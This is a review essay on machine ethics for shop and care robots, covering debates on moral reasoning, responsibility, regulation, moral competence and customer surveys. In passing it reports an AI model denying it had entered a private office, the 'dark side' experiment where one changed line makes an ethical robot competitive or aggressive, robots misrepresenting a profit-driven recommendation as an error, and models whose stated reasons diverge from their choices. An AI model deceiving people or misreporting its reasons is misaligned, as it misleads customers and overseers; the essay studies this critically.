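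Some machine ethicists expect the public to have more trust in robots that can reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people would be trusting the algorithm, its designer or the process that produced it. They suggest opening the algorithm to inspection, holding designers to a code of conduct and certifying the process. They also think it is contradictory to ask people to trust a robot while arguing that it needs morals because nobody can predict its behaviour.

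In Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Erica Neely replies that people trust one another without being transparent or perfectly consistent. That answers the supposed contradiction, but the replies concede most of the other objections. Winfield notes that nobody has tested the claim about trust in the field, and he doubts it. Formosa and Ryan think that trust doesn't settle the matter. A care robot that reasons morally might even decide to deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

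Moral reasoning might also stop people from misusing robots, but it is often unclear what counts as misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking, and a woman who has had a few drinks and needs it to escape a violent partner. They also imagine an elderly person asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Neely, in Poulsen and colleagues, argues that the right response depends on what the robot is for. A robot that someone has accepted as a carer has some reason to refuse, though less if the person is dying and the wine is a comfort. A robot meant only to help with physical tasks should bring the wine.

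Formosa and Ryan point out that a car without moral reasoning can't consider the danger the woman is in. The case shows how badly a fixed rule can fail, but not that a car with moral reasoning would judge well. A button that connects her to a human operator who can release the lock might serve her better.

The most ambitious hope is that robots will behave better than people, since they don't get tired or favour their relatives. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling a robot morally better assumes that there are moral truths and that people can know them, which philosophers dispute. This objection is weak because a shopper can see, without a theory of moral truth, that an assistant who never cheats customers is better in that respect than one who sometimes does. The Andersons rely only on agreement among ethicists.

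Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry about "moral deskilling", the possibility that people who leave moral decisions to machines will become worse at making them. Poulsen compares this to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful. Neither side measures this loss. The behaviour of current models, including the one that denied having entered a private office, is a better reason to doubt that robots will be morally superior.

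Finally, building moral machines might teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it won't, because people's moral judgments depend more on emotions, circumstances and evolution than on ethical theories. This objection is too sweeping, since the Andersons' medical program produced a principle that they believe nobody had stated before. But the benefit comes from research, and philosophers can learn from that research without care homes buying robots.

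Winfield takes almost this position in Poulsen and colleagues. He studies moral robots as a scientist but is sceptical about using them in the real world. In 2019 he thought a moratorium was premature because the only robots with explicit moral reasoning were laboratory prototypes. Language models have since made it harder to say what a moratorium would cover. A shop robot that runs on a language model can discuss right and wrong with customers even if its maker never advertised the ability.

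### Who answers for the robot

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is more concerned with responsibility. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people own robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she finds owning them acceptable only because robots are not persons. She would treat a robot like any other tool, so the operator would be at fault for damage it causes unless the maker built it badly, in which case the operator could sue the maker.

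Bryson illustrates the danger with unstaffed railway stations. Machines can sell tickets, but if a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or get a passenger a taxi to the airport. The company now owes its passengers only what a machine can provide, and the company chose how much to spend on that machine. In a later post on Freedom to Tinker, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, Bryson defines a moral agent as something that society holds responsible for the changes it causes. Under this definition, society partly decides what counts as a moral agent, and she thinks it should decide that robots do not.

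The philosopher Deborah Johnson agrees that computers are not moral agents, but denies that they are morally neutral. Johnson, in *Computer systems*, starts from a standard account of action with five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause what the agent does.
4. What the agent does has an effect.
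5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Computers can meet the last four conditions if "internal states" replaces "mental states" in the third. They cannot meet the first, because they have no intentions that arise from freedom. But their designers build purposes into them, so when a computer does something, the designer, the machine and the user act together. Johnson wants moral scrutiny of all three.

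Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but it was there, ready to explode, because of what they did intend. A retailer that puts a robot on the shop floor is in the soldiers' position, and the customer is in the child's. Johnson extends the argument to programs that learn. If the people who design and use such a program can't tell what it will do, they are taking a risk, and their ignorance doesn't make the program an independent agent. By the same argument, a retailer is not excused if it cannot predict what its language model will say to a customer.

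Others think that ignorance can leave a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is fully responsible for what a machine does. People are normally responsible only for things they could control and either intended or could foresee. Misselhorn argues in DWIH New York's *An Interview with Dr. Catrin Misselhorn* that a machine might act immorally without anyone meeting these conditions. Making users accept responsibility when they switch the machine on would not solve this, because they rarely have the information or the time to judge the risk.

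Formosa and Ryan would close such gaps by law. Makers or owners could be liable for a robot as dog owners are for a dog, and compulsory insurance could cover the cost. This settles who pays, but it may not satisfy victims who want someone punished. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) adds that responsibility comes in degrees and that members of a "responsibility network" can share it. For instance, a maker might be responsible for a faulty sensor and a shop for what it tells the robot to sell. True gaps are probably rare in retail, because a shop can foresee that a robot that composes its own sentences will sometimes mislead someone, even if it may not foresee the particular sentence.

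Both camps would blame a robot's designers and builders if it behaved unethically, including the Andersons in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues. A robot can therefore reason about ethics without relieving its maker of responsibility. Firms might still try to use the robot's ethical reasoning as an excuse, although the legal scholar Antonia Waltermann considers it a misconception that people could hide behind AI if it were made legally responsible.

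### The "dark side" experiment

Winfield also helped supply one of the best arguments for regulating firms. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a robot, Walter, that helps its owner beat a swindler in a shell game by pointing to the cup that hides the ball. To help her, Walter has to predict her choices and know what she wants, and a robot could use the same knowledge to cheat her.

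They tested a simpler version with two Nao robots, each 60 cm tall. One stood in for the human and walked towards one of two "buttons" on the floor without information about which was correct. The other had that information and ran a program similar to Winfield's consequence engine. About once a second, the program evaluated five moves: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either one. It predicted where each move would leave both robots and gave each robot a score, from about 0.08 for standing on the wrong button to nearly 1 for being well away from it. A single line of code determined which robot's score the program used to choose a move.

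| Version | What it maximised | If the "human" headed for the correct button | If the "human" headed for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Did not interfere | Waved and pointed to the correct one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went for the correct button itself | Went for the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | The human's score, multiplied by −1 | Pointed to the wrong one | Did nothing |

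The experiment shows how easily a programmer can corrupt an ethical robot, but not how easily that robot could fool a person, because the stand-in was programmed to follow the other robot's pointing. A robot without any ethics is just as easy to corrupt. For example, a shop could change one line of code so that its robot ranks products by profit instead of by what is best for the customer. The ethical robot is more dangerous after such a change because it has a model of what the person wants and will do. A robot that runs on a language model may have much of this knowledge even if it was not designed to be ethical.

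Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation.

### Laws and standards in December 2026

The European Union now has much of this legislation, and designers can also follow voluntary standards.

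| Law or standard | Subject | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Physical safety of personal care robots | 2014 edition; a revision extends it to service robots generally |
| BS 8611 | Ethical hazards in robot design | 2023 edition, which replaced that of 2016 |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | 2021 edition |
| EU machinery law | Safety of machines, including robots | 2006 directive, until a new regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027 |
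| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | New rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading consumers | Since December 2007 |

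BS 8611, a British guide, extends safety engineering to ethics. Designers list ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, then estimate each risk and reduce it, as they would for a sharp edge. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for different groups of people. At one level, users can ask a robot why it just did something, and at the next they can ask what it would do in a given situation. A robot can answer both questions without any moral reasoning. Winfield, who led the work on this standard, asks for the same abilities in care robots in a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, so that an elderly person can learn what to expect from the robot.

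The AI Act gives shoppers only limited protection from manipulation. It bans deceptive techniques that seriously distort a person's decisions, and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. But the ban applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A care robot that persuaded a confused resident to hand over her savings might fall under the ban, while a shop robot that sold someone an unnecessarily expensive pan probably would not. The Act's disclosure rule requires makers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require anyone to reveal a profit margin. Product liability law won't help the customer who bought the pan either, because it covers harms such as injury and property damage, not the extra money she spent.

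Ordinary consumer law is more useful. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader may not deceive the average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made, even with factually correct statements. The robot's answer that the more expensive pan is better could therefore be unlawful even though the pan is better made. This duty falls on the trader, so a court would not have to decide whether the robot is a moral agent.

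### The sales policy as the moral decision

The critics think the important moral decision about the pan is the shop's sales policy. A responsible retailer would remove profit margins from the robot's ranking, have the robot record what each customer asked for and what it recommended, and name a manager to handle complaints. A responsible maker would not offer a hidden setting that favours profitable products. Inspectors could check all this fairly easily by reading the ranking rule or sending in test customers who say they have small hobs.

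The approach works less well when the policy doesn't cover a case. Suppose a customer wants a pan for her father, whose hands shake, and the robot recommends a heavy one because it heats evenly. The robot has followed an honest policy, but nobody considered tremors when writing the policy. The retailer could add a rule about weight, limit the robot to approved answers, or make it call a shop assistant whenever someone mentions a health problem. Any of these would make the robot safer, but the last two would make it less useful to a shop that bought it to save on assistants.

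## The case for meeting people's moral expectations

If a customer said the pan was for a man whose hands shake, a good human shop assistant would realise without needing a rule that weight matters more than even heating. Most customers would expect this. The third view of the design goal starts from such expectations. On this view, people should be able to treat a service robot as a moral partner that knows what they expect, acts accordingly and can explain itself when something goes wrong.

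The psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University are the best-known advocates of this view. Malle's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), an article on Robohub, describes safety features, such as an iron's automatic shut-off, as the simplest form of machine morality. He thinks robots that work with people need more. Like Misselhorn, he argues that designers can't foresee everything. He adds that people understand each other by assuming that others have reasons for what they do and follow shared norms, and that a robot that made the same assumptions could predict people much better.

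In a 2014 interview in Brown Alumni Magazine, *Right from Wrong*, Malle asked readers who were uneasy about moral robots to imagine instead a robot that cares for their ailing mother without regard for politeness, respect or autonomy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably reply that people do not have to leave her alone with a robot.

### Competence instead of agency

Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment, moral decision and moral communication. The list covers abilities that ordinary people expect of one another and isn't meant to settle what "true" moral competence is. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations, if it seems to have norms and at least one of the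 other four elements.

They set aside the question of whether a robot is a moral agent, partly because the usual criteria, such as consciousness, free will or a soul, raise more questions than they answer. The term "moral agent" also combines things that can occur separately, including the ability to choose, a grasp of norms and whatever makes someone a fitting target of blame. A security robot might be good at recognising theft but unable to work out how to respond. These abilities also come in degrees, as they do in children. Engineers can therefore work on one ability at a time, and a care-home robot may need a different mix from a shop robot.

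### Norms

A norm is a shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a given setting. Malle speculates that people know more norms than they know words. Malle and Scheutz make three claims about how norms work.

Norms depend on context, which people recognise from cues such as the place, the time of day, their roles and how well they know each other. A shop robot may ask a customer how much she wants to spend, but a stranger at a bus stop may not ask her this.

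People constantly update their norms by watching what others expect, what they punish and how reliably they comply, as travellers do in a new country. A shop robot that greets regular customers by mentioning their last purchase might notice that some wince, and should learn to stop.

Third, norms form a flexible hierarchy. Concrete rules, such as "quote the shelf price", serve broader principles, such as "be straight with customers", which serve values such as fairness. Some norms at each level matter more than others, but their order of importance changes with the context. For example, the robot should normally let a customer finish her sentence, but it should interrupt if she is about to touch a hot demonstration hob.

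People may think a robot understands norms if it applies the right ones in each situation, learns new ones and reorders them sensibly. In 2015 Malle and Scheutz thought AI could already do this in a limited setting, such as caring for elderly people at home. But they acknowledged that research offered little guidance on how the human mind represents norms.

In their later chapter *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz say that nobody could program the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots have to learn them. Malle says people learn norms by instruction and by noticing regularities, judging how strict a rule is by how strongly others react when someone breaks it. Since a robot can't spend years growing up in a family, he suggested showing it films and television, with people helping to label what it saw. Language models have since learned from a far larger written record.

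A shop robot that learns norms from people's reactions can miss some wrongs, because people react only to what they notice. If the robot steers a customer towards the expensive pan and she never finds out, she won't complain. The robot could quickly learn not to be rude but still treat steering customers as acceptable.

### Vocabulary and judgment

A moral vocabulary includes words for norms and personal qualities, for violations, and for responses such as blame and forgiveness. Malle and Scheutz proposed starting with a structured list of keywords. Language models have made vocabulary the easiest of the five elements, and a shop robot that runs on a language model can use "fair" and "misleading" correctly. Malle and Scheutz expected a robot's judgments, decisions and communication to show more convincingly that it had mastered these words.

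Moral judgment begins with noticing that someone has broken a norm. Blaming the person also requires knowing what they caused, whether they meant to, and what they could and should have done differently. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people think she did it intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt supports that judgment, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room suggests an accident.

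The shop robot would need the same ability if a customer walked towards the door with a pan she hadn't paid for. She might be stealing it, or she might want to see its colour in daylight. If the robot accused her of theft in both cases, people would conclude that it could detect a missing payment but not judge a person's intentions.

Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, but they think a robot may have to express some. If it said in a flat voice that a man deserved "a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child, it could upset the people around it, who expect condemnation to come with concern or outrage.

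A robot may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. If it had let the woman with the pan go because it thought she was too old to steal, it would have been right only by luck. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models can judge acts much as people do while attributing different motives to those involved, which matters because blame depends on motive.

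### Decision and communication

Recognising a violation doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Young children can spot many violations but have trouble applying the same norms to their own plans. For moral decisions, Malle and Scheutz want the robot to show "reasoned choice". It should identify its goals and options, find and weigh relevant information, and choose an action, but be ready to revise it. The shop robot would ask about the customer's hob before recommending the cheaper pan. If she then said she was about to move to a house with a large cooker, it would reconsider.

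None of this requires free will in the philosophers' sense. Malle and Scheutz argue that most people understand free will as little more than the ability to choose and act without much obstruction. They cite experiments in which people blamed robots for violations, and argue that blame can regulate a robot only if the robot learns from it. A robot that apologises for bad advice and later gives the same advice doesn't meet this standard.

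Malle and Scheutz also deny that the robot has to feel other people's pain. If it reduced their pain by paying careful attention to their situation, few people would deny that it was acting morally. People do want to see that the robot cares, but Malle and Scheutz think people judge this by what it attends to, prioritises and helps with. A shop robot could show care for the man with the tremor by asking whether he can lift a full pan.

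The last element, moral communication, matters because people use it to regulate one another's behaviour. A morally competent robot can criticise others, but Malle and Scheutz expect people to see the robot as low in status. It should therefore sometimes hold back its criticism unless safety is at stake. It can also explain its own violations. People expect such an explanation to give the reasons that justify an intentional act or the causes that excuse an accident.

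Suppose a shop's robot recommends a pan, and the customer returns it because it doesn't work on her induction hob. If the robot misread the label, it should say so and say what it will check next time. But if it recommended the pan because the shop ranks products by profit, "sorry, I made a mistake" would be the wrong explanation, since it presents a policy as an accident, though the customer would probably accept the apology.

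### Coeckelbergh on moral appearances

Malle and Scheutz describe what would lead people to regard a robot as morally competent. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) argues that people are justified in relying on such appearances. He starts from the standard view that agents are responsible only if they act freely and know what they are doing. This view is hard to apply to robots because nobody can observe their mental states, if they have any, though nobody can observe other people's either.

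In practice, people hold each other responsible based on appearance and behaviour. Even in a murder trial, the court relies on a reconstruction of events and does not observe the defendant's free will directly. Coeckelbergh calls the agency and responsibility that people ascribe on this basis "virtual", and thinks a robot can have both to the extent that it appears similar to a human.

He thinks some impressions are more adequate than others, as with reconstructions of a crime, and the same would apply to a customer's view of a robot. He also says that virtual responsibility justifies only virtual blame, so a retailer couldn't use this theory to shift real blame onto its robot.

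In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh extends the argument to emotions. He worries that robots which only followed rules might be "psychopathic", and thinks moral machines should at least appear to have emotions. Others object that such robots deceive people. He quotes Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argue that elderly people who feel loved by a robot usually do so because they are mistaken about what it is.

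Coeckelbergh divides the objection into three claims and answers each:

- **The robot intends to deceive.** It can't, because intention requires consciousness. The designer might intend to deceive, but usually just wants people to communicate with the robot naturally.
- **Its emotions are not real.** People happily engage with film characters whose emotions are artificial. What matters is whether an emotional response suits the situation.
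- **It pretends to be a kind of thing it is not.** He thinks people may eventually stop caring about this, though it will be hard to give up such a deep-rooted expectation.

For the present, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking these objections.

His answer about intention is his least convincing when the robot works in a shop. He accepts that some designers or deployers have bad intentions, but thinks this is unusual because designers want users to accept the robot. A retailer that wants to sell people overpriced pans also wants them to accept the robot, and has more reason than most to make it likeable.

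### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

The philosopher John Danaher also defends judging robots by their behaviour, but on a different question. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, asks whether robots have *moral status*, meaning that people have duties towards them. For example, it might be wrong to damage a robot or erase its memories without a good moral reason. He begins with Sophia, a humanlike robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in October 2017. Critics thought it absurd to grant a machine such standing because it looked and acted a little like a person. Danaher argues that performance can be enough:

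1. If a robot is "roughly performatively equivalent" to something that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can be roughly equivalent in this way.
3. Therefore, it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

A robot is roughly equivalent to a dog, for example, if it consistently behaves like one in the ways that matter. If people owe dogs certain duties because dogs can feel pain, they owe the same duties to a robot that consistently behaves as if it is in pain.

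Danaher calls this theory *ethical behaviourism*. It is a claim about evidence and leaves open what minds are. He can accept that moral status ultimately depends on consciousness, but he thinks behaviour is the only practical way to tell whether a being is conscious. He would even give full moral status to a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that acts exactly like a human but has no inner experience.

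Danaher's argument is about what people owe a robot. How well a shop robot treats people is a separate question, but someone could adapt the argument to it. If behaviour is enough to show that a human assistant can tell right from wrong, perhaps it is enough for a robot too. Danaher's definitions would make this a demanding test. He requires consistent behaviour, so one pleasant conversation wouldn't count for much. He also counts every observable pattern as behaviour, including recordable brain activity. By that standard, the robot's behaviour would seem to include how its software ranks the pans and how it treats the next hundred customers, neither of which the customer at the counter can see.

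*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique, argues that the theory is strongest as an inference to the best explanation: people should ascribe pain to a dog, for instance, because pain best explains its behaviour. If so, how and why someone built a robot also matters. When a human assistant talks a customer out of buying an expensive pan, a good explanation is that he wants to help her. When a robot does the same, the retailer may have programmed it to give up a small sale now to win her trust for a larger one later.

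### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a version in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than they would by chance.

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw problems with this. Talking well about morality is different from acting well, so they considered giving judges descriptions of what the human and the machine had done. Judges might also recognise the machine because it behaves better than people do. They described a *comparative* test, in which judges decide which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they don't choose it more often than the human. Even this test may be too easy to pass, since people often behave badly.

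In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the test with 299 American adults, who rated moral evaluations without knowing that some came from people and others from OpenAI's GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness, which is consistent with passing the comparative test. But when asked to identify the source, they could often tell which came from the AI. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) attributes this to GPT-4's lower emotional engagement. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test for a reason largely unrelated to the quality of its moral reasoning.

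Thomas Arnold and Scheutz had already argued against the moral Turing test in 2016, on the grounds that it shouldn't be based on imitation, even when it is about actions. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. It might also behave less well than it could, because matching humans is enough to pass. They propose verification instead, which would require designers to make the system's reasoning transparent and accountable, and to show that it reliably predicts what the system will do.

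Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, also object that the test examines conversation, when morality is mainly about action. Einar Duenger Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further defence in 2025, after a paper by Diane Proudfoot.

The objection about conversation applies to the shop. If customers questioned the robot and an honest human assistant from behind a screen, both would say that sellers shouldn't mislead people. The customers still wouldn't know which pan the robot would recommend when the shop earned more on one of them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found this kind of gap between what Anthropic's models wrote and what they did.

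Scheutz helped develop both the theory of moral competence and the case against the moral Turing test. The two positions are compatible because a designer can use people's expectations to decide which abilities a robot needs, and verification to check that it has them.

### Designing the display and the decision separately

The main objection to this view is that a robot built to seem moral may not be moral. Coeckelbergh and Danaher would reply that people also judge one another by what they can observe. This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of consciousness before trusting a robot's advice, since people trust pharmacists without such proof.

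The reply is weaker when the worry is about the robot's decisions. A person's kind manner is some evidence of kind intentions, because manner and choices come from the same mind. Most people would find it hard to pretend to be kind for years with everyone who knows them, though some swindlers manage it.

Engineers can design how a robot expresses itself separately from how it makes decisions. One company might supply the warm voice and the concerned tilt of the head, while the retailer supplies the ranking of pans. If the retailer then started ranking the pans by profit, the voice would sound just as warm, so customers couldn't tell from the robot's warmth which ranking it used. Using a single language model to write the robot's sentences and choose its recommendations doesn't necessarily solve this, because the reason it gives may have played no part in its choice.

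Designers who follow Malle and Scheutz face a difficulty because some of the signs that lead people to ascribe moral competence to a robot are easier to build than the competence itself. A firm can add an apology to its robot in an afternoon, but teaching it to notice when a pan is too heavy for someone takes longer. Malle and Scheutz say that caring should show in the robot's actions, which are better evidence than its tone. But customers see only some of those actions, and experiments show how easily a robot can seem ethical without being so.

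Designers could reduce the problem by basing the robot's explanations on how it made its decisions. When a customer asked why it had recommended a pan, the robot would report the factors that had affected the ranking, including the shop's profit. An inspector could test this by changing the profit on one pan and asking for advice again. If the recommendation changed but the explanation stayed the same, the explanation would not reflect how the robot had chosen.

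## What customers name when asked about robot ethics

Designers who want a robot to meet people's moral expectations can ask people what they expect. Stock-Homburg and Kegel (2025), in *Ethical Considerations in Customer–Robot Service Interactions*, reviewed two decades of research on the ethics of customer–robot encounters, found more than 55 studies, and called the field fragmented. An earlier review, *Service robots, customers and service employees* (2020), found that research on service robots was largely conceptual and mostly about whether people would start using them. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an ethical question. Some include whether a robot seems like a social being, and others include what happens when a robot gets stuck on the way to a hotel room.

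### Worries about jobs and privacy

For *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022) surveyed 341 people with an average age of 33. Each watched a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics, talking with people at a table on a Swiss business-school campus while someone operated it from a tablet. They then rated statements about service robots from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers estimated how well each of six "ethical issues" predicted people's intention to use such a robot, holding the other five constant.

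| Issue | Typical statement | Mean rating | Effect on intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job replacement | Service robots will contribute to unemployment | 5.25 | None found |
| Privacy | I mind giving a robot personal information | 5.09 | −0.178 |
| Responsibility | The law, and punishment, should apply to robots | 4.62 | 0.079 |
| Trust and safety | I see service robots as safe | 4.43 | 0.380 |
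| Social cues | I see service robots as social actors | 3.90 | 0.325 |
| Autonomy | A service robot should be able to act on its own | 3.46 | None found |

An effect of 0.380 means someone who scores one standard deviation higher on trust and safety would be expected to score 0.38 standard deviations higher on intention to use the robot.

People agreed most strongly that robots would take jobs, but this didn't predict whether they wanted to use one. Privacy ratings did, though they varied about as much as the ratings for jobs, so uniform answers about jobs don't explain the difference. This may be partly due to the wording, because "Robots will contribute to unemployment" is a forecast that someone can believe without thinking job losses are morally wrong. A guest who does think they're wrong may still ask the robot for directions, since refusing won't restore the receptionist's job.

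The means don't form a simple ranking of worries, because a high score means worry about jobs but confidence about safety. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues also had to drop unreliable statements, which apparently left only one each for jobs, privacy and responsibility. They had predicted that people would be keener to use a robot if the company took responsibility for it, but the remaining statement on responsibility was about punishing robots. The one they seem to have dropped said the company is responsible if its robot misinforms a customer, which is much closer to what the woman buying a pan would need to know.

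### What hotel guests raise

Interviews let people bring up issues that a questionnaire might leave out. Lin (2023), in *Exploring Ethical Implications of Adopting Autonomous Service Robots (ASRs) in Hospitality*, gathered the views of 57 people. Seventeen gave individual interviews and 22 joined focus groups. The other 18 were customers at Las Vegas hotels who had used a delivery robot, a robot bartender or a chatbot that answers text messages, which Lin counts as a service robot. Lin grouped their concerns into eight themes:

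| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Privacy | A robot in a guest's room might record private conversations |
| Security | The hotel might sell guests' data, or hackers might steal it |
| Safety | A delivery robot might carry traces of peanut to a guest with an allergy |
| Transparency | A hotel might assign guests to a robot without telling them first |
| Fairness | A chatbot that offers only English excludes many visitors |
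| Socialization | A robot bartender can't provide the conversation that some people want |
| Autonomy | Guests might not be able to choose a person instead of a robot |
| Responsibility | A delivery robot might get stuck, with nobody available to sort it out |

*Consumers' Ethical Perceptions of Autonomous Service Robots in Hotels* (2023), a journal article on the same research, keeps the eight themes and divides each into two narrower issues. Most participants worried about job losses, which the article places under socialization.

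Some of these complaints are about ordinary bad service. A slow robot annoys guests without wronging them, but a guest who pays for the wrong drink and can't get a refund has a moral complaint against the hotel. The interviewers asked people directly which ethical issues worried them, and this may have encouraged them to describe any fault as an ethical one. Lin's interviews therefore show the range of people's concerns better than how common or serious each one is.

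One participant raised a case that designers could easily miss. A customer who feels unsafe can give a human bartender a code word and get help, but the participant doubted that this would work with a robot.

### Assisting staff or replacing them

People's worries about jobs may affect what they think of the firm even if they still use its robot. McLeay, Osburg and colleagues tested this in *Replaced by a Robot* with vignette studies, in which people judge a described or filmed scene instead of taking part in it. They asked 563 British adults to imagine checking in for a flight or visiting a duty-free shop during a stopover. Depending on the version, a humanoid robot helped the staff, replaced them, or was absent.

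Replacing human staff with a robot lowered ratings of the firm's ethical reputation by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and raised ratings of its innovativeness by about 0.25 points. People liked the service more because the firm seemed innovative, but less because it seemed less ethical.

When the robot only assisted staff, the firm's ethical reputation fell by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The drop was similar in size when the robot replaced staff, and McLeay and colleagues compared each kind of robot with no robot, not with each other. Their results support the claim that replacing staff harms a firm's reputation, but they don't show that using robots as assistants avoids the harm.

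In a second study, 400 people imagined a restaurant or an insurance agency that had replaced its staff with a humanoid robot or a plainer machine with the same abilities. They thought the humanoid fitted less well with the firm's social responsibilities, although both machines had taken the same jobs. A firm could therefore look more ethical by buying a less human-looking robot, without doing anything for the staff.

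*Where have the ethical and moral standards landed?* (Jin, 2023) reports two similar experiments about restaurants, with 348 and 324 participants. Jin wanted to compare "mechanical" AI, which does routine tasks, with "intuitive" AI, which makes recommendations and responds to emotions. But the scenarios described the mechanical kind as designed to complement people and the intuitive kind as designed to replace low-skilled service workers, so the results can't separate reactions to a robot's abilities from reactions to job losses.

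The paper's findings are too inconsistent to establish how much diners care about waiters' jobs. It concludes that the threat to jobs makes intuitive AI less acceptable, but in its first experiment people accepted intuitive AI more readily than mechanical AI, by 5.70 to 4.91 on a seven-point scale. In the second, they accepted mechanical AI more readily when the scenario made the interaction sound straightforward, and intuitive AI when it made the interaction sound like an abstract simulation of human qualities.

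Jin's questionnaire asked people to rate whether the AI was misleading, withheld information or was too eager to sell them things they didn't need, which are the kinds of wrong the cookware robot might commit. But the scenarios gave them no facts about the AI's honesty, so they could only guess.

### Companion robots and the worries of ethicists

Some ethicists, such as the Sparrows, think that the comfort robot pets offer older people depends on deception. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) checked whether potential buyers share such worries. In November 2018 they let visitors to an exhibition handle four robots and toys, including Paro, a robot seal often used in dementia care, and a cheaper robot cat. In a questionnaire afterwards, 67 visitors, with an average age of 28, first answered an open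 question about their ethical concerns, then rated seven listed concerns from 1 (not at all a concern) to 7 (very much a concern).

| Concern | People who raised it unprompted | Mean rating when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access for poorer people | 0 | 4.72 |
| Use for carers' convenience | 0 | 3.98 |
| Treating older people like children | 1 | 3.45 |
| Deception | 4 | 3.44 |
| Less human contact | 7 | 3.06 |
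| Injury or harm | 2 | 2.38 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2.17 |

Forty of the 67 respondents said they had no ethical concerns, and 39 would have bought one of the robots for an older relative. Bradwell and colleagues conclude that the public and ethicists have different priorities, and that ethical objections are unlikely to stop relatives from buying these robots.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The participants were mostly young people who had chosen to visit an exhibition about technology and relationships, and only 11 had a relative with diagnosed dementia. They were also judging robots that other people would live with. Someone who might one day mistake the seal for a live animal could feel differently about deception. The ethicists may be right even if most people are unconcerned, since a survey can't settle whether deceiving a person with dementia is wrong.

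The low rating for privacy may also reflect the kind of robot. A toy cat that purrs when someone strokes it threatens privacy less than a hotel robot with cameras does.

The table also shows how much the answers depend on how the question is asked. Nobody raised unequal access in answer to the open question, but it came first when people saw it on a list. Less human contact was the concern people raised most often, but it came fifth out of seven on the list. People may not think of a robot's price as an ethical issue until a questionnaire presents it as one, although several had already said they wouldn't buy a robot because it cost too much. A list can remind people of things they care about, but it can also make minor concerns look serious.

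Whoever writes a list of ethical concerns has a lot of influence. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) compiled one for robot designers from the research literature and had two focus groups of technology ethicists check it. This is a sensible way to collect possible harms, but it can't establish which ones matter to users.

### Inexperience, and the gap between worry and use

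Many of the people in these studies knew little about robots. Of the 563 people in McLeay and colleagues' first study, 490 had no experience with AI, and 33 of Lin's 57 participants had none with service robots. Their answers may owe more to films and news stories than to their own experience with robots. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* cites a literature review that found positive attitudes more often in studies with real robots than in those with hypothetical ones.

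But experience might also reveal problems that people hadn't imagined. More than half of Lin's inexperienced participants said they would probably try a hotel robot out of curiosity, but participants were more hesitant about using one a second time.

Answers also depend on who is asked. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older adults who had met a humanoid robot rated it more highly as a companion and assistant than professional caregivers did. A care home that consulted only its staff might underestimate how much its residents would like a robot.

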